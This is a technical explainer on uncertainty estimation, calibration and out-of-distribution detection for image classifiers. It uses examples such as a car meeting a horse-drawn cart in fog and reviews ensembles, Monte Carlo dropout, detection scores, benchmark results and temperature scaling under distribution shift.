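Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. If the training data contains no horse-drawn carts, the network has no basis for classifying one, however clear the picture. Adding pictures of carts would solve this problem, whereas a car in fog needs another sensor or a lower speed. A softmax can learn to express the ambiguity of a vehicle seen in fog, but nothing in it makes confidence fall for an unfamiliar cart.

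The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Uncertainty about the foggy vehicle is irreducible only if the system has nothing but that image, since radar or the next ten frames might resolve it. If the training data contained no fog, the same image raises both kinds of uncertainty.

Researchers also classify similar cases differently. Pearce and colleagues treat a handwritten digit halfway between 1 and 7 as a case of aleatoric uncertainty. Valdenegro-Toro's *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (2021) lists visual similarity between classes as epistemic, and uncertainty about the position of an object's bounding box as both.

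Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also get mixed up. A network learns to estimate aleatoric uncertainty from its training data, and what it learned may not hold for new data. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) trained 100 networks to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty reproduced known patterns in familiar conditions but got worse under distribution shift, as more of the uncertainty became epistemic. Networks that process camera images have the same problem.

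### Estimating what a model has not learned

The most common approach is to collect several predictions for the same picture and see whether they agree. A deep ensemble trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and averages their outputs. The networks learn similar answers for pictures like those in the training data, but nothing forces them to agree on other pictures.

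Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, measures how spread out a set of scores is, and it splits an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. For $M$ networks with scores $p_1, \dots, p_M$ and average $\bar{p}$,

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \text{disagreement}$$

If four networks all give the foggy vehicle 0.5 for "lorry" and 0.5 for "bus", the entropy of their average prediction and each network's own entropy are both 0.69. The disagreement, which is the difference between the two, is zero. For the horse-drawn cart, two networks give "lorry" 0.99 and two give it 0.01. The average is again 0.5, with entropy 0.69, but each network's own entropy is only 0.06, so the disagreement is 0.64. The average of the networks' own entropies is usually treated as aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

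If all four networks call the cart a lorry with 0.99 confidence, their disagreement is zero and the ensemble is as wrong as any one of them. Networks with the same design and training data can easily share a mistake like this.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. The Monte Carlo version keeps doing so in use, runs the picture through the network many times and averages the results. Bayesian methods replace each weight with a distribution of plausible values and draw several sets of weights. Doing this only for the last layer takes much less computation, but every set of weights then receives the same features, so it can't help if a cart's features match a lorry's.

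Distance-aware methods replace the last layer with one whose confidence depends on how close an image's features are to reference points learned from the training data. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts from similarity to known examples, can serve as this layer if it uses a suitable measure of similarity. It still depends on the network's features, so a cart whose features are close to those of lorries will count as close to the training data.

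The table compares computing requirements, using the formulas from Ovadia, Nado and colleagues' *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). $k$ is the number of predictions and $z$ is the number of reference points.

| Method | Computation per picture | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 pass | 1 network |
| Deep ensemble | $k$ passes | $k$ networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout | $k$ passes | 1 network |
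| Bayesian last layer | 1 pass, plus $k-1$ passes through the last layer | 1 network and a second copy of the last layer |
| Gaussian process last layer | 1 pass, plus about $z^3$ operations | 1 network and about $z^2$ numbers |

If the last layer takes 1% of the computation, ten predictions from a Bayesian last layer take 9% more computation than one pass, while ten from an ensemble take 900% more. For a camera that delivers ten images a second, this difference can determine which methods are fast enough. An ensemble of $k$ networks also takes $k$ times as long to train. The extra computation may be one reason these methods were rare in practice. Of 16 real applications that Valdenegro-Toro surveyed in 2021, only a breast cancer detector used an ensemble, and it did so to improve accuracy, ignoring the disagreement between the networks.

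Researchers have tried to get the benefit of an ensemble with less computation. Li and Hoiem trained a single network to imitate an ensemble of ten, but temperature scaling did best among methods that run only one network. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble, which packs several members into one network, behaves more like a single model than a true ensemble.

In *Asymmetric Duos*, Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025) paired a large network with a much smaller one of a different design. They averaged the two networks' logits using weights fitted on held-out data, so a useless partner ends up with a weight near zero. In one pair, the large network takes 15 billion operations per image and the small one takes 1.6 billion, which adds 11% to the computation. In their tests, small partners that added 10 to 20% usually made the pair more accurate than the large network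 alone and better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Calibration barely changed, because temperature scaling had already removed most of the calibration error.

### The test under increasing corruption

In the experiment that most later work refers to, Ovadia and colleagues trained and tuned networks on clean data, then tested them on steadily worse data. For images, they used a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blur, at five strengths each, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The correct labels stay the same, so accuracy and calibration are easy to measure.

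They compared a plain network, temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten, Monte Carlo dropout, a fully Bayesian network and two cheaper methods that treat only the last layer as uncertain. Their measures were accuracy, log loss, Brier score and ECE. The table gives the ECE in the middle of the 80 corrupted versions and at the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceed:

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
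|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Bayesian last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |
| Dropout on last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Fully Bayesian network | 0.064 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

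Every method got worse as the corruption got stronger. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on clean and slightly corrupted pictures, but ensembles and dropout were better calibrated under heavier corruption. Good calibration on familiar data was usually a poor predictor of calibration on corrupted pictures. On a separate task, predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.097 to 0.113.

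Ensembles performed best overall. They were the most accurate on corrupted images, and their lead in calibration was largest on the most corrupted ones. Most of the gain came from the first five networks in the ensemble. Doubling the number of filters in a single network improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium and high corruption. Dropout was a good second, but the researchers averaged 128 passes per image, so in this experiment it took far more computing time than the ensemble.

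The ranking didn't hold on every dataset. On handwritten digits, the fully Bayesian network was the least accurate on clean images but performed best on images that were strongly rotated or shifted sideways. It was hard to get working on larger tasks, and the ImageNet comparison doesn't include it. When the researchers showed the digit networks pictures of letters, for which every answer is wrong, most methods still gave high confidence.

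On a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, the best method's confidence was off by 11 percentage points or more on average (an upper quartile of 0.110), which is far from safe. The corruptions are also artificial, whereas real fog changes how drivers and pedestrians behave as well as how the image looks.

### Larger pretrained models

Ovadia and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, but developers now usually start from a foundation model, a large model already trained on millions of images, and adapt it to their task. Small networks trained from scratch haven't improved. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, the strongest corruption raised a single network's expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-10 from 0.034 to 0.323 and lowered its accuracy from 94% to 56%.

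Pretraining does help calibration under real shifts. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* compares 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts in scanner, hospital, place and population. Models adapted from foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. A further test suggested that the cause was pretraining, not model size. Ensembles of three models improved calibration further, and ensembles of adapted foundation models did best. Zhou and colleagues note that ensembling helps less when all members start from the same pretrained model, because they tend to end up similar. The ensembles of three mixed different models, which may be why they still helped.

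Some newer networks become better calibrated as image quality drops. When Hekler and colleagues tested their underconfident networks on corrupted ImageNet pictures, accuracy fell as usual, but expected calibration error (ECE) fell too. The improvement is not very reassuring, because it came from two errors offsetting each other. Corruption raises confidence relative to accuracy, and these networks' confidence had started out too low. On a newly collected ImageNet test set, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

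Correcting the underconfidence first removes this protection. At the strongest corruption, the ECE of one newer network, EVA, was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling fitted on clean pictures than with no correction. The pattern also disappeared when the researchers adapted the networks to pictures of skin disease, where ECE rose along with the error rate, as it does for older networks.

Whether confidence is too high or too low depends on the model. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), the raw scores of CLIP and the similar model SigLIP are nearly uniform across classes, so their confidence is far too low, while ordinary classifiers become somewhat overconfident when images differ from their training data.

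Researchers are still developing uncertainty estimates that need less computation. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) presents EUA-Cal, which had a lower ECE than most rival methods at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Pre-trained VLMs via Riemannian Flow Matching* (2026) returns to the idea of distance, estimating how densely familiar data fill the region of a vision-language model's feature space where a new input lands. Its estimates ranked at or near the top on both of the paper's measures for familiar and shifted images, while the results of rival methods varied more.

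Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 networks on satellite images. They froze the networks, most of them pretrained, and trained only a simple classifier on top, a common way of using such models. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth, and almost every model became more overconfident. Ranking the models by calibration on clean images barely helped predict their ranking under cloud.

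The usual remedies did little. For the models pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures, ECE at the third level of cloud was 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped partially, but they consisted of five simple classifiers that all received the same features from one frozen network, which is a much weaker test of ensembling than ten separate networks. Replacing the classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean pictures, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Lehmann and colleagues first used a Gaussian process that measured distance between features, but it gave unstable results, so they switched to a simpler one.

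Models pretrained on satellite images were no more accurate on corrupted images than models pretrained on everyday photographs, and they were more overconfident. Their features changed less when cloud or noise covered the image. On a scale where 1 means the arrangement of the features is unchanged, the satellite models scored about 0.82 and the others 0.61. This fits the explanation by Pearce and colleagues, because confidence hardly changes if the features hardly change, even when the image no longer contains the information needed for the answer. However, this is only a correlation, and one model, Panopticon, had equally rigid features but was the least overconfident of all.

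Lehmann and colleagues also let the models skip the 10% of pictures on which they were least confident. On clean pictures, this raised accuracy on the rest. The gain shrank to nothing as the corruption increased, and for a few models it became a small loss.

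## Telling unfamiliar inputs from wrong predictions

Under heavy cloud, skipping the least confident pictures no longer made the satellite classifiers more accurate. Engineers can instead add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which rejects pictures that don't resemble the training data. This helps only to the extent that the unfamiliar pictures are the ones the classifier gets wrong, and often they are not.

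### Three separate questions

Before a car acts on an answer, its designers want to know whether the input is unlike the training data, whether the answer is wrong, and whether an error would cause harm. The first two questions give four cases:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary lorry in daylight gets the label "lorry" | A distant motorcycle at dusk, like many in the training pictures, gets the label "bicycle" |
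| Unfamiliar input | A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume gets the label "pedestrian" | A horse-drawn cart, absent from the training pictures, gets the label "lorry" |

A perfect OOD detector flags the costume and the cart, while a perfect error detector flags the motorcycle and the cart. A car with only an OOD detector may therefore brake for a costume it had labelled correctly and get no warning about the motorcycle.

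The harm from a wrong label depends on how the car uses it. Calling the cart a lorry is harmless if the car only has to steer around it, but dangerous if the planner predicts that the cart will pull away at a lorry's speed.

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) lists three causes of failure in automated driving: ambiguous or damaged input, a poorly designed or insufficiently trained model, and unfamiliar data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection addresses only the last.

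"Unfamiliar" is also harder to define than "wrong". Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears. A picture of a house number is clearly an outlier, but people can disagree about whether an ape of a breed missing from the training pictures is one. They can still check whether the classifier called it an ape without settling that disagreement.

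### Four ways to score unfamiliarity

The common scores need no retraining. They use either the network's logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ or its features $h$, the list of numbers the last layer receives. The detector flags a picture when the score crosses a threshold.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest one in 2017, the maximum softmax probability, which is the ordinary confidence score. A low value counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. The energy score uses the size of the logits as well as the differences between them:

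$$s_{\text{energy}} = T \ln \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, usually 1, and a low value again suggests an unfamiliar picture. The launcher classifier gave a confidence of 0.90 for both the logits 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5 and the logits −6.0, −8.5 and −9.5. The energy score distinguishes these two pictures, at 4.1 for the first and −5.9 for the second.

Energy fails when the logits grow with distance from the training data. In the earlier example with logits $2x$ for "lorry" and $x$ for "bus", a typical lorry at $x = 1$ has an energy of 2.3 and the strange picture at $x = 10$ has an energy of 20, so the detector would rate the strange picture as more familiar.

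The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's features are from those of the nearest class:

$$d(h) = \min_k\,(h - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_k)$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average of class $k$'s training features, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the features vary within classes. Dividing by this variation gives a difference more weight in a feature that varies little. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a difference of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the distance in the first and 25 in the second. If the lorries in the example have a standard deviation of 0.5 around $x = 1$, the picture at $x = 10$ has a distance of 324, compared with about 1 for a typical lorry.

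This treats each class as a single cloud of points. The nearest-neighbour score drops that assumption and takes the distance from a picture's features to the $k$-th closest training picture:

$$d_k(h) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

It needs a stored collection of training features to search. Neither distance can flag a cart whose features match a lorry's.

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) studied hospital records instead of images and found that confidence failed on extreme inputs. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care, then multiplied one randomly chosen measurement by up to 10,000. For most models, uncertainty became worse than random guessing at identifying the corrupted records. The exceptions included two models that measure how typical a record is of the training data. Even these two mostly failed to flag types of patients missing from the training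 data, except newborns, who differed most from the other patients.

### Measuring a detector

AUROC here is the chance that a familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than an unfamiliar one. It summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working system uses only one.

The second common measure, FPR95, is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which pictures count as positives. If unfamiliar pictures do, FPR95 is the false-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of them. Most image benchmarks count familiar pictures as positives, and all the figures below use that definition. FPR95 is then the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. An FPR95 of 60% means that the detector misses 60% of unfamiliar pictures and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones.

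AUROC and FPR95 can give different results. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on one network with many collections of unfamiliar pictures. On two of the collections, the best AUROC was almost the same, at 0.842 and 0.833, but the lowest FPR95 was 65.0% on one and 48.2% on the other.

### When unfamiliar pictures are rare

Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar pictures are. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) point this out for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. AUROC compares one familiar picture with one unfamiliar picture, regardless of how many there are of each. However, the share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common unfamiliar pictures are.

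Suppose that 1 frame in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar frames with false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. In a million frames:

1. There are 1,000 unfamiliar frames, and the detector flags 950 of them.
2. There are 999,000 familiar frames, and it flags 49,950 of them.
3. Of the 50,900 alarms, 950 are real, or 1.9%.

If half of the frames were unfamiliar, as in a typical laboratory comparison, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real. At ten frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate produces a false alarm every two seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, that rate would have to fall to about 1 in 1,050.

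Waiting for several alarms in a row removes fewer false alarms than one might expect, because whatever causes a false alarm in one frame, such as an odd shadow, is often still there in the next.

### Selective prediction

Selective prediction starts from errors instead of unfamiliarity. A system has a classifier $m$ and a score $g$, and it abstains when the score is too low:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} m(x) & \text{if } g(x) \ge \tau \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

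Any score can serve as $g$, including the four above once the distances are negated. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that the system answers, and *risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold $\tau$ lowers coverage and, if the score is good, also lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage.

Suppose a system gives ten answers and two are wrong. If the score ranks the wrong ones last, risk is zero up to 80% coverage, 11% at 90% and 20% at 100%. If the score ranks them first, risk is 100% when the system answers only one or two inputs, and no threshold brings it below 20%.

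The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all coverages, so lower is better. It is 0.03 for the good ranking, 0.49 for the bad one and 0.20 on average for a random one. Making fewer mistakes overall also lowers a classifier's AURC. If an engineer knows how many abstentions the system can tolerate, the risk at the corresponding coverage is more useful than the average.

### Which scores catch errors?

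Jaeger and colleagues argue that most research on OOD detection is meant to catch a classifier's failures but doesn't measure how well detectors do this. The usual test counts it as correct when a detector accepts a familiar picture, even if the classifier gets that picture wrong. So they compared 13 scores from several research fields by AURC, on six collections of images. Their tests covered ordinary pictures, corrupted ones, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes.

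No method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across this range. The plain softmax score, or its average over 50 passes with Monte Carlo dropout, was best or close to best on everything except new classes. OOD methods did well on new classes, especially those very different from the training data, but did clearly worse than the softmax baselines on corrupted images and new varieties.

Jaeger and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer on broad groups of CIFAR-100 classes, leaving one class out of each group, and then tested it on the missing classes. AURC, where lower is better, was 0.070 with softmax confidence and 0.158 with the Mahalanobis distance. Softmax confidence also did better on corrupted pictures, with 0.069 against 0.083. The Mahalanobis distance did better when a Vision Transformer trained on house numbers was tested on the everyday objects of CIFAR-10, with 0.049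 against 0.053.

In the same comparison, disagreement between dropout passes, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, was not especially good at detecting new classes. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore had little practical value here.

Part of the softmax's poor reputation may come from rounding. With the usual 32-bit numbers, the confidence rounds to exactly 1 when the top logit is far enough above the rest, so the system cannot rank its most confident answers. For the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.859 with 32-bit numbers and 0.949 with 64-bit numbers. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax also reduces the problem.

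The study predates several newer detectors, including improved versions of the Mahalanobis distance, so its ranking may be out of date. Its argument for scoring detectors on errors doesn't depend on that ranking.

### Limits on what a detector can learn

OOD detectors usually learn from familiar examples only. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when that can work in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* They call OOD detection learnable for a set of situations if one algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get as close as we like to the best available detector in every situation. They proved that, barring trivial cases, no algorithm can do this for the set of all possible situations.

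Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is enough to cause the failure. Suppose that in dense fog a lorry and a horse-drawn cart produce exactly the same picture, and that a share $\alpha$ of these pictures show carts. A detector that accepts the picture is wrong with probability $\alpha$, and one that flags it is wrong with probability $1 - \alpha$. The best choice is to accept the picture when carts are rarer than lorries and flag it otherwise. But the training data contain no carts, so $\alpha$ can't be estimated from them. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, a detector that always accepts is wrong on 90% of these pictures, while the best one is wrong on 10%.

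Learning to tell familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones can be impossible even when no input could be both. Fang and colleagues proved this in a second impossibility result, which covers sets of detectors that have limited flexibility but can accept infinitely many inputs, as many neural networks can. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extended the result to detectors of any kind, and to a weaker definition of learnability that lets the necessary number of examples differ from one situation to another. A finite number of examples always leaves gaps where unfamiliar inputs may lie.

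Several restrictions make learning possible again:

- **A gap.** Suppose that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms disappear as the examples fill the familiar region. If that region also has a limited size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough.
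- **Smoothness.** Garov and Chaudhuri show that learning is also possible without overlap if the density of the familiar inputs, or of the unfamiliar ones, changes gradually from place to place.
- **Few familiar distributions.** If there are finitely many, and the inputs stay within a bounded range, Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable exactly when one detector can be nearly the best for all the unfamiliar data that might accompany each of them.
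- **Finitely many inputs.** For fully connected networks and no overlap, this condition is both necessary and sufficient. Digital pictures meet it, but a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels has about $10^{7398}$ possible versions, so it offers little practical help.

The first restriction is reasonable for a network that reads house numbers and receives a photograph of a forest, but much harder to justify for a car that was trained to recognise lorries and encounters a cart in fog. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work in every setting, and they do not settle when detection is feasible for unfamiliar inputs close to the training data.

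### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

Benchmarks show the same divide. OpenOOD, a standard one, treats the 1,000 classes of ImageNet as familiar. Its "near" collections show other things that resemble those classes, and its "far" collections show things such as plants and textures. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, report these AUROC values:

| Score | Vision Transformer, near | Vision Transformer, far | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far |
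|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.735 | 0.860 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.624 | 0.790 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.739 | 0.907 | 0.686 | 0.903 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.790 | 0.927 | 0.554 | 0.741 |
| Mahalanobis with features scaled to equal length | 0.799 | 0.933 | 0.747 | 0.951 |

The Mahalanobis distance is among the best scores for the Vision Transformer, but for ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, it is barely better than chance on near pictures. An engineer therefore can't choose a score based on results from a different network. All five scores do worse on near pictures than on far ones.

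Shin and Kim explain that a far unfamiliar picture mostly fails to activate the features typical of the class the network assigns to it, while a near unfamiliar picture activates them about as much as a familiar one does. They find the 16 feature directions most active for each class, measure a Mahalanobis distance only within those directions, and add it to an existing score. This raised AUROC on near pictures in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. For the softmax score on the Vision Transformer, AUROC rose from 0.735 to 0.781. One of the better combinations on that network reached 0.815 but still accepted 63% of near unfamiliar pictures.

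Detectors built on vision-language models such as CLIP work differently. The designer lists the names of the familiar classes and adds "negative" names for other things. With $a(x,t)$ as the strength of the match between picture $x$ and name $t$, the score is the share that goes to familiar names:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{familiar}} a(x,t)}{\sum_{\text{familiar}} a(x,t) + \sum_{\text{negative}} a(x,t)}$$

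If a horse-drawn cart has a match of 1 with "lorry" and 9 with the negative name "horse-drawn cart", its score is 0.1 and the detector flags it. Without that name on the list, "lorry" may get most of the total, and the detector then accepts the cart.

*TINS* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the limits of a fixed list by learning new negative descriptions during use, from pictures the detector flags as possibly unfamiliar. Across four collections of far pictures, the method had an AUROC of 0.985 and an FPR95 of 6.7%, compared with an FPR95 of 14.0% for the best earlier method. On OpenOOD's near pictures, its FPR95 was 57.9%. Where unfamiliar pictures are rare, many of the flagged pictures would be familiar, and learning from them could make the detector reject pictures it should accept. A penalty that keeps new descriptions away from the familiar classes should limit this.

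Other detectors of this type show a similar spread. For the detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), FPR95 ranged from 0.4% on pictures from iNaturalist, a nature collection, to 70.0% on the hardest near collection. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) used a multimodal large language model and lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by less than one percentage point compared with an earlier method. *Beyond Raw Similarity* (2026) argues that the match between picture and text is itself the weak point because it is badly calibrated and unreliable under distribution shift.

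Rozumnyi and colleagues built the hardest test of the group from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. They took pictures that people had originally given one of the 1,000 labels, but that a later check could not place in any class. Annotators kept 655 that clearly showed something else, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". The best of 21 detectors on eight conventional networks accepted 64.4% of them as familiar. The best vision-language detector, which used negative names written by a GPT model, accepted about 51%.

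When the researchers gave the same vision-language model the correct names of the objects as negatives, FPR95 fell to 6.0%. The model could therefore tell the pictures apart, and the difficulty was in listing the right names beforehand, which is hardest for unexpected objects. The collection is unusually difficult by design, since every picture had already misled a person. With the same network, the lowest FPR95 was 1.2% on a collection of plants and 65.0% on this one, so an FPR95 for "unfamiliar images" means little without the name of the collection.

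### Pictures chosen to mislead

Unlike most of these collections, ImageNet-O contains pictures selected to defeat a detector. According to Rozumnyi and colleagues, its makers searched pictures from outside the 1,000 classes and kept those to which ResNet-50 gave a confident but necessarily wrong label. A softmax threshold on that network would therefore accept them. A newer network with its best detector accepted 18.0%, so changing the system removes much of the effect but not all of it.

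An opponent can select pictures in the same way, testing them against the detector in use or a similar one and keeping only those it accepts. Adding a second detector makes the search harder, but some pictures may still pass both. Detection rates measured on ordinary pictures are therefore a poor guide for a weapon or a security camera, where somebody has a reason to look for pictures that fool the detector.

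## Adjusting confidence when conditions change

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector either accepts or rejects a picture, but many pictures fall in between. In light fog, for example, a classifier may still be right three times in four. A planner can use its answers if they come with a confidence score of 0.75. A score of 0.95 would mislead the planner, and rejecting the picture would discard a useful answer.

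Temperature scaling can produce the lower score if engineers find the right temperature for the fog. Some methods for finding it need labelled pictures from several conditions, some need unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, and some need only the picture the camera has just taken.

### Labelled pictures from several conditions

A single temperature for mixed conditions is a compromise. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, fitted one temperature to ImageNet photographs in 76 conditions, made up of clean pictures and 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. Calibration looked good over the whole mixture but was much worse in individual conditions. Their alternative gives every picture its own temperature:

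1. For each condition $k$, fit a temperature $\hat{T}_k$ on labelled pictures from that condition alone.
2. Take the features $\Psi(x)$ that the network computes for each of these pictures, and fit a linear regression that predicts $\hat{T}_k$ from them.
3. For a new picture, compute the features, predict a temperature and divide the logits by it.

In use, nobody has to tell the system which condition it is in, because the regression predicts the temperature from the picture's features. Suppose that clear pictures need a softmax temperature of 1 and foggy ones need 2. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, confidence is 0.87 in clear weather and 0.67 in fog. If a hazy picture's features lie halfway between those of clear and foggy pictures, the regression predicts a temperature of 1.5, and confidence is 0.75.

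The table gives the average ECE of one network design, ResNet-50, in conditions that the team did not use for calibration:

| Pictures | No correction | One temperature | A temperature per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 0.069 | 0.057 | 0.046 |
| Microscope images of cells | 0.262 | 0.138 | 0.053 |
| Landmarks | 0.114 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

The ImageNet test is the easiest of the three because the team calibrated on clean pictures and on corruptions of strength 1 and 5, then tested on the strengths in between. The cell images are a better test because they come from 14 experiments not used in calibration. Across all three collections, the method beat a single temperature in more than half of the new conditions and did slightly worse in the rest. It improved most where the single temperature had left an ECE above 0.08.

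Yu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in a new condition. The bound grows with the distance between that condition and the closest mixture of the known ones. A mixture of foggy days and clear nights contains no foggy nights, so a car maker with labelled pictures of those two conditions still has no assurance about foggy nights.

### Unlabelled pictures from the new conditions

Labels are expensive, but a car can easily record pictures in a new place. Importance weighting uses such pictures to decide how much each old, labelled picture should count. If $p(x)$ is how often a picture occurs in the old data and $q(x)$ how often it occurs in the new, its weight is $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. When the correct label for a given picture has not changed,

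$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\,w(x) \times \text{loss}\,]$$

Engineers can therefore fit the temperature for the new place on old pictures by multiplying each picture's log loss by its weight. The car in the earlier example again has a classifier that gives every answer a confidence of 0.90 and is right 95% of the time by day and 70% at night. Night frames make up 20% of the calibration data and 60% of the frames in a northern winter. Each night frame gets a weight of 3 and each day frame a weight of 0.5, so weighted accuracy is 0.2 × 3 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.80. This equals the true winter accuracy, and calculating it requires no labelled winter pictures.

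Nobody knows $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for real photographs. Park, Bastani and colleagues estimate the weight by training a second network to tell old pictures from new ones (*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, 2020). If the network is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns a picture probability $g(x)$ of being old, then $w(x) = (1 - g(x))/g(x)$. For a night frame, $g$ is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, so the weight is 3.

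Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, tried a similar method on a network that had learned to read handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and was right 70% of the time on the USPS collection. Ordinary temperature scaling on MNIST left the network badly calibrated on USPS. The weighted version calibrated it almost as well as using the USPS labels did.

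The method fails when the correct label changes. For example, it would leave the score for a speed limit sign at 0.99 in France, because the picture is as common there as in Britain and the old label is in miles per hour. It also fails when the old data contain too few pictures like the new ones. If night scenes make up only 5 of 5,000 calibration pictures but 60% of the pictures in use, each of the five gets a weight of 600. Together they carry 60% of the total weight, so one wrong answer among them changes the temperature a great deal. If the calibration data contain no night pictures, the weight is undefined. Park and colleagues' bound on the calibration error multiplies the second network's error by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest possible weight. That factor is 256 when $U$ is 3 and 14,641 when $U$ is 10.

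Engineers can shrink the extreme weights, but this corrects for less of the shift. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) raises the weights to several powers, from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction), and averages the resulting models. It does this for least-squares prediction rather than confidence scores, but the trade-off is the same. The methods in both 2020 papers instead look for features in which old and new pictures resemble each other, so that no weight grows very large. This can hide real differences. Calibration can get worse even when the features are aligned successfully, according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection. Weighted conformal prediction applies the same weights to lists of possible labels.

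### Only the current picture

A car that drives into a fog bank has no time to collect a sample of foggy pictures. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, set the temperature from the picture's distance to the training data:

$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, s_l(x)$$

Here $s_l(x)$ is the nearest-neighbour distance from OOD detection, measured in the features of layer $l$. The team fits the weights $w_l$ on ordinary calibration data and requires them to be non-negative, since a negative weight would raise confidence for strange pictures. For example, with $w_0 = 1$, a single layer of weight 2, and logits of 4, 2 and 0, a picture at distance 0.1 gets a temperature of 1.2 and a confidence of 0.82, while one at distance 0.6 gets a temperature of 2.2 and a confidence of 0.64.

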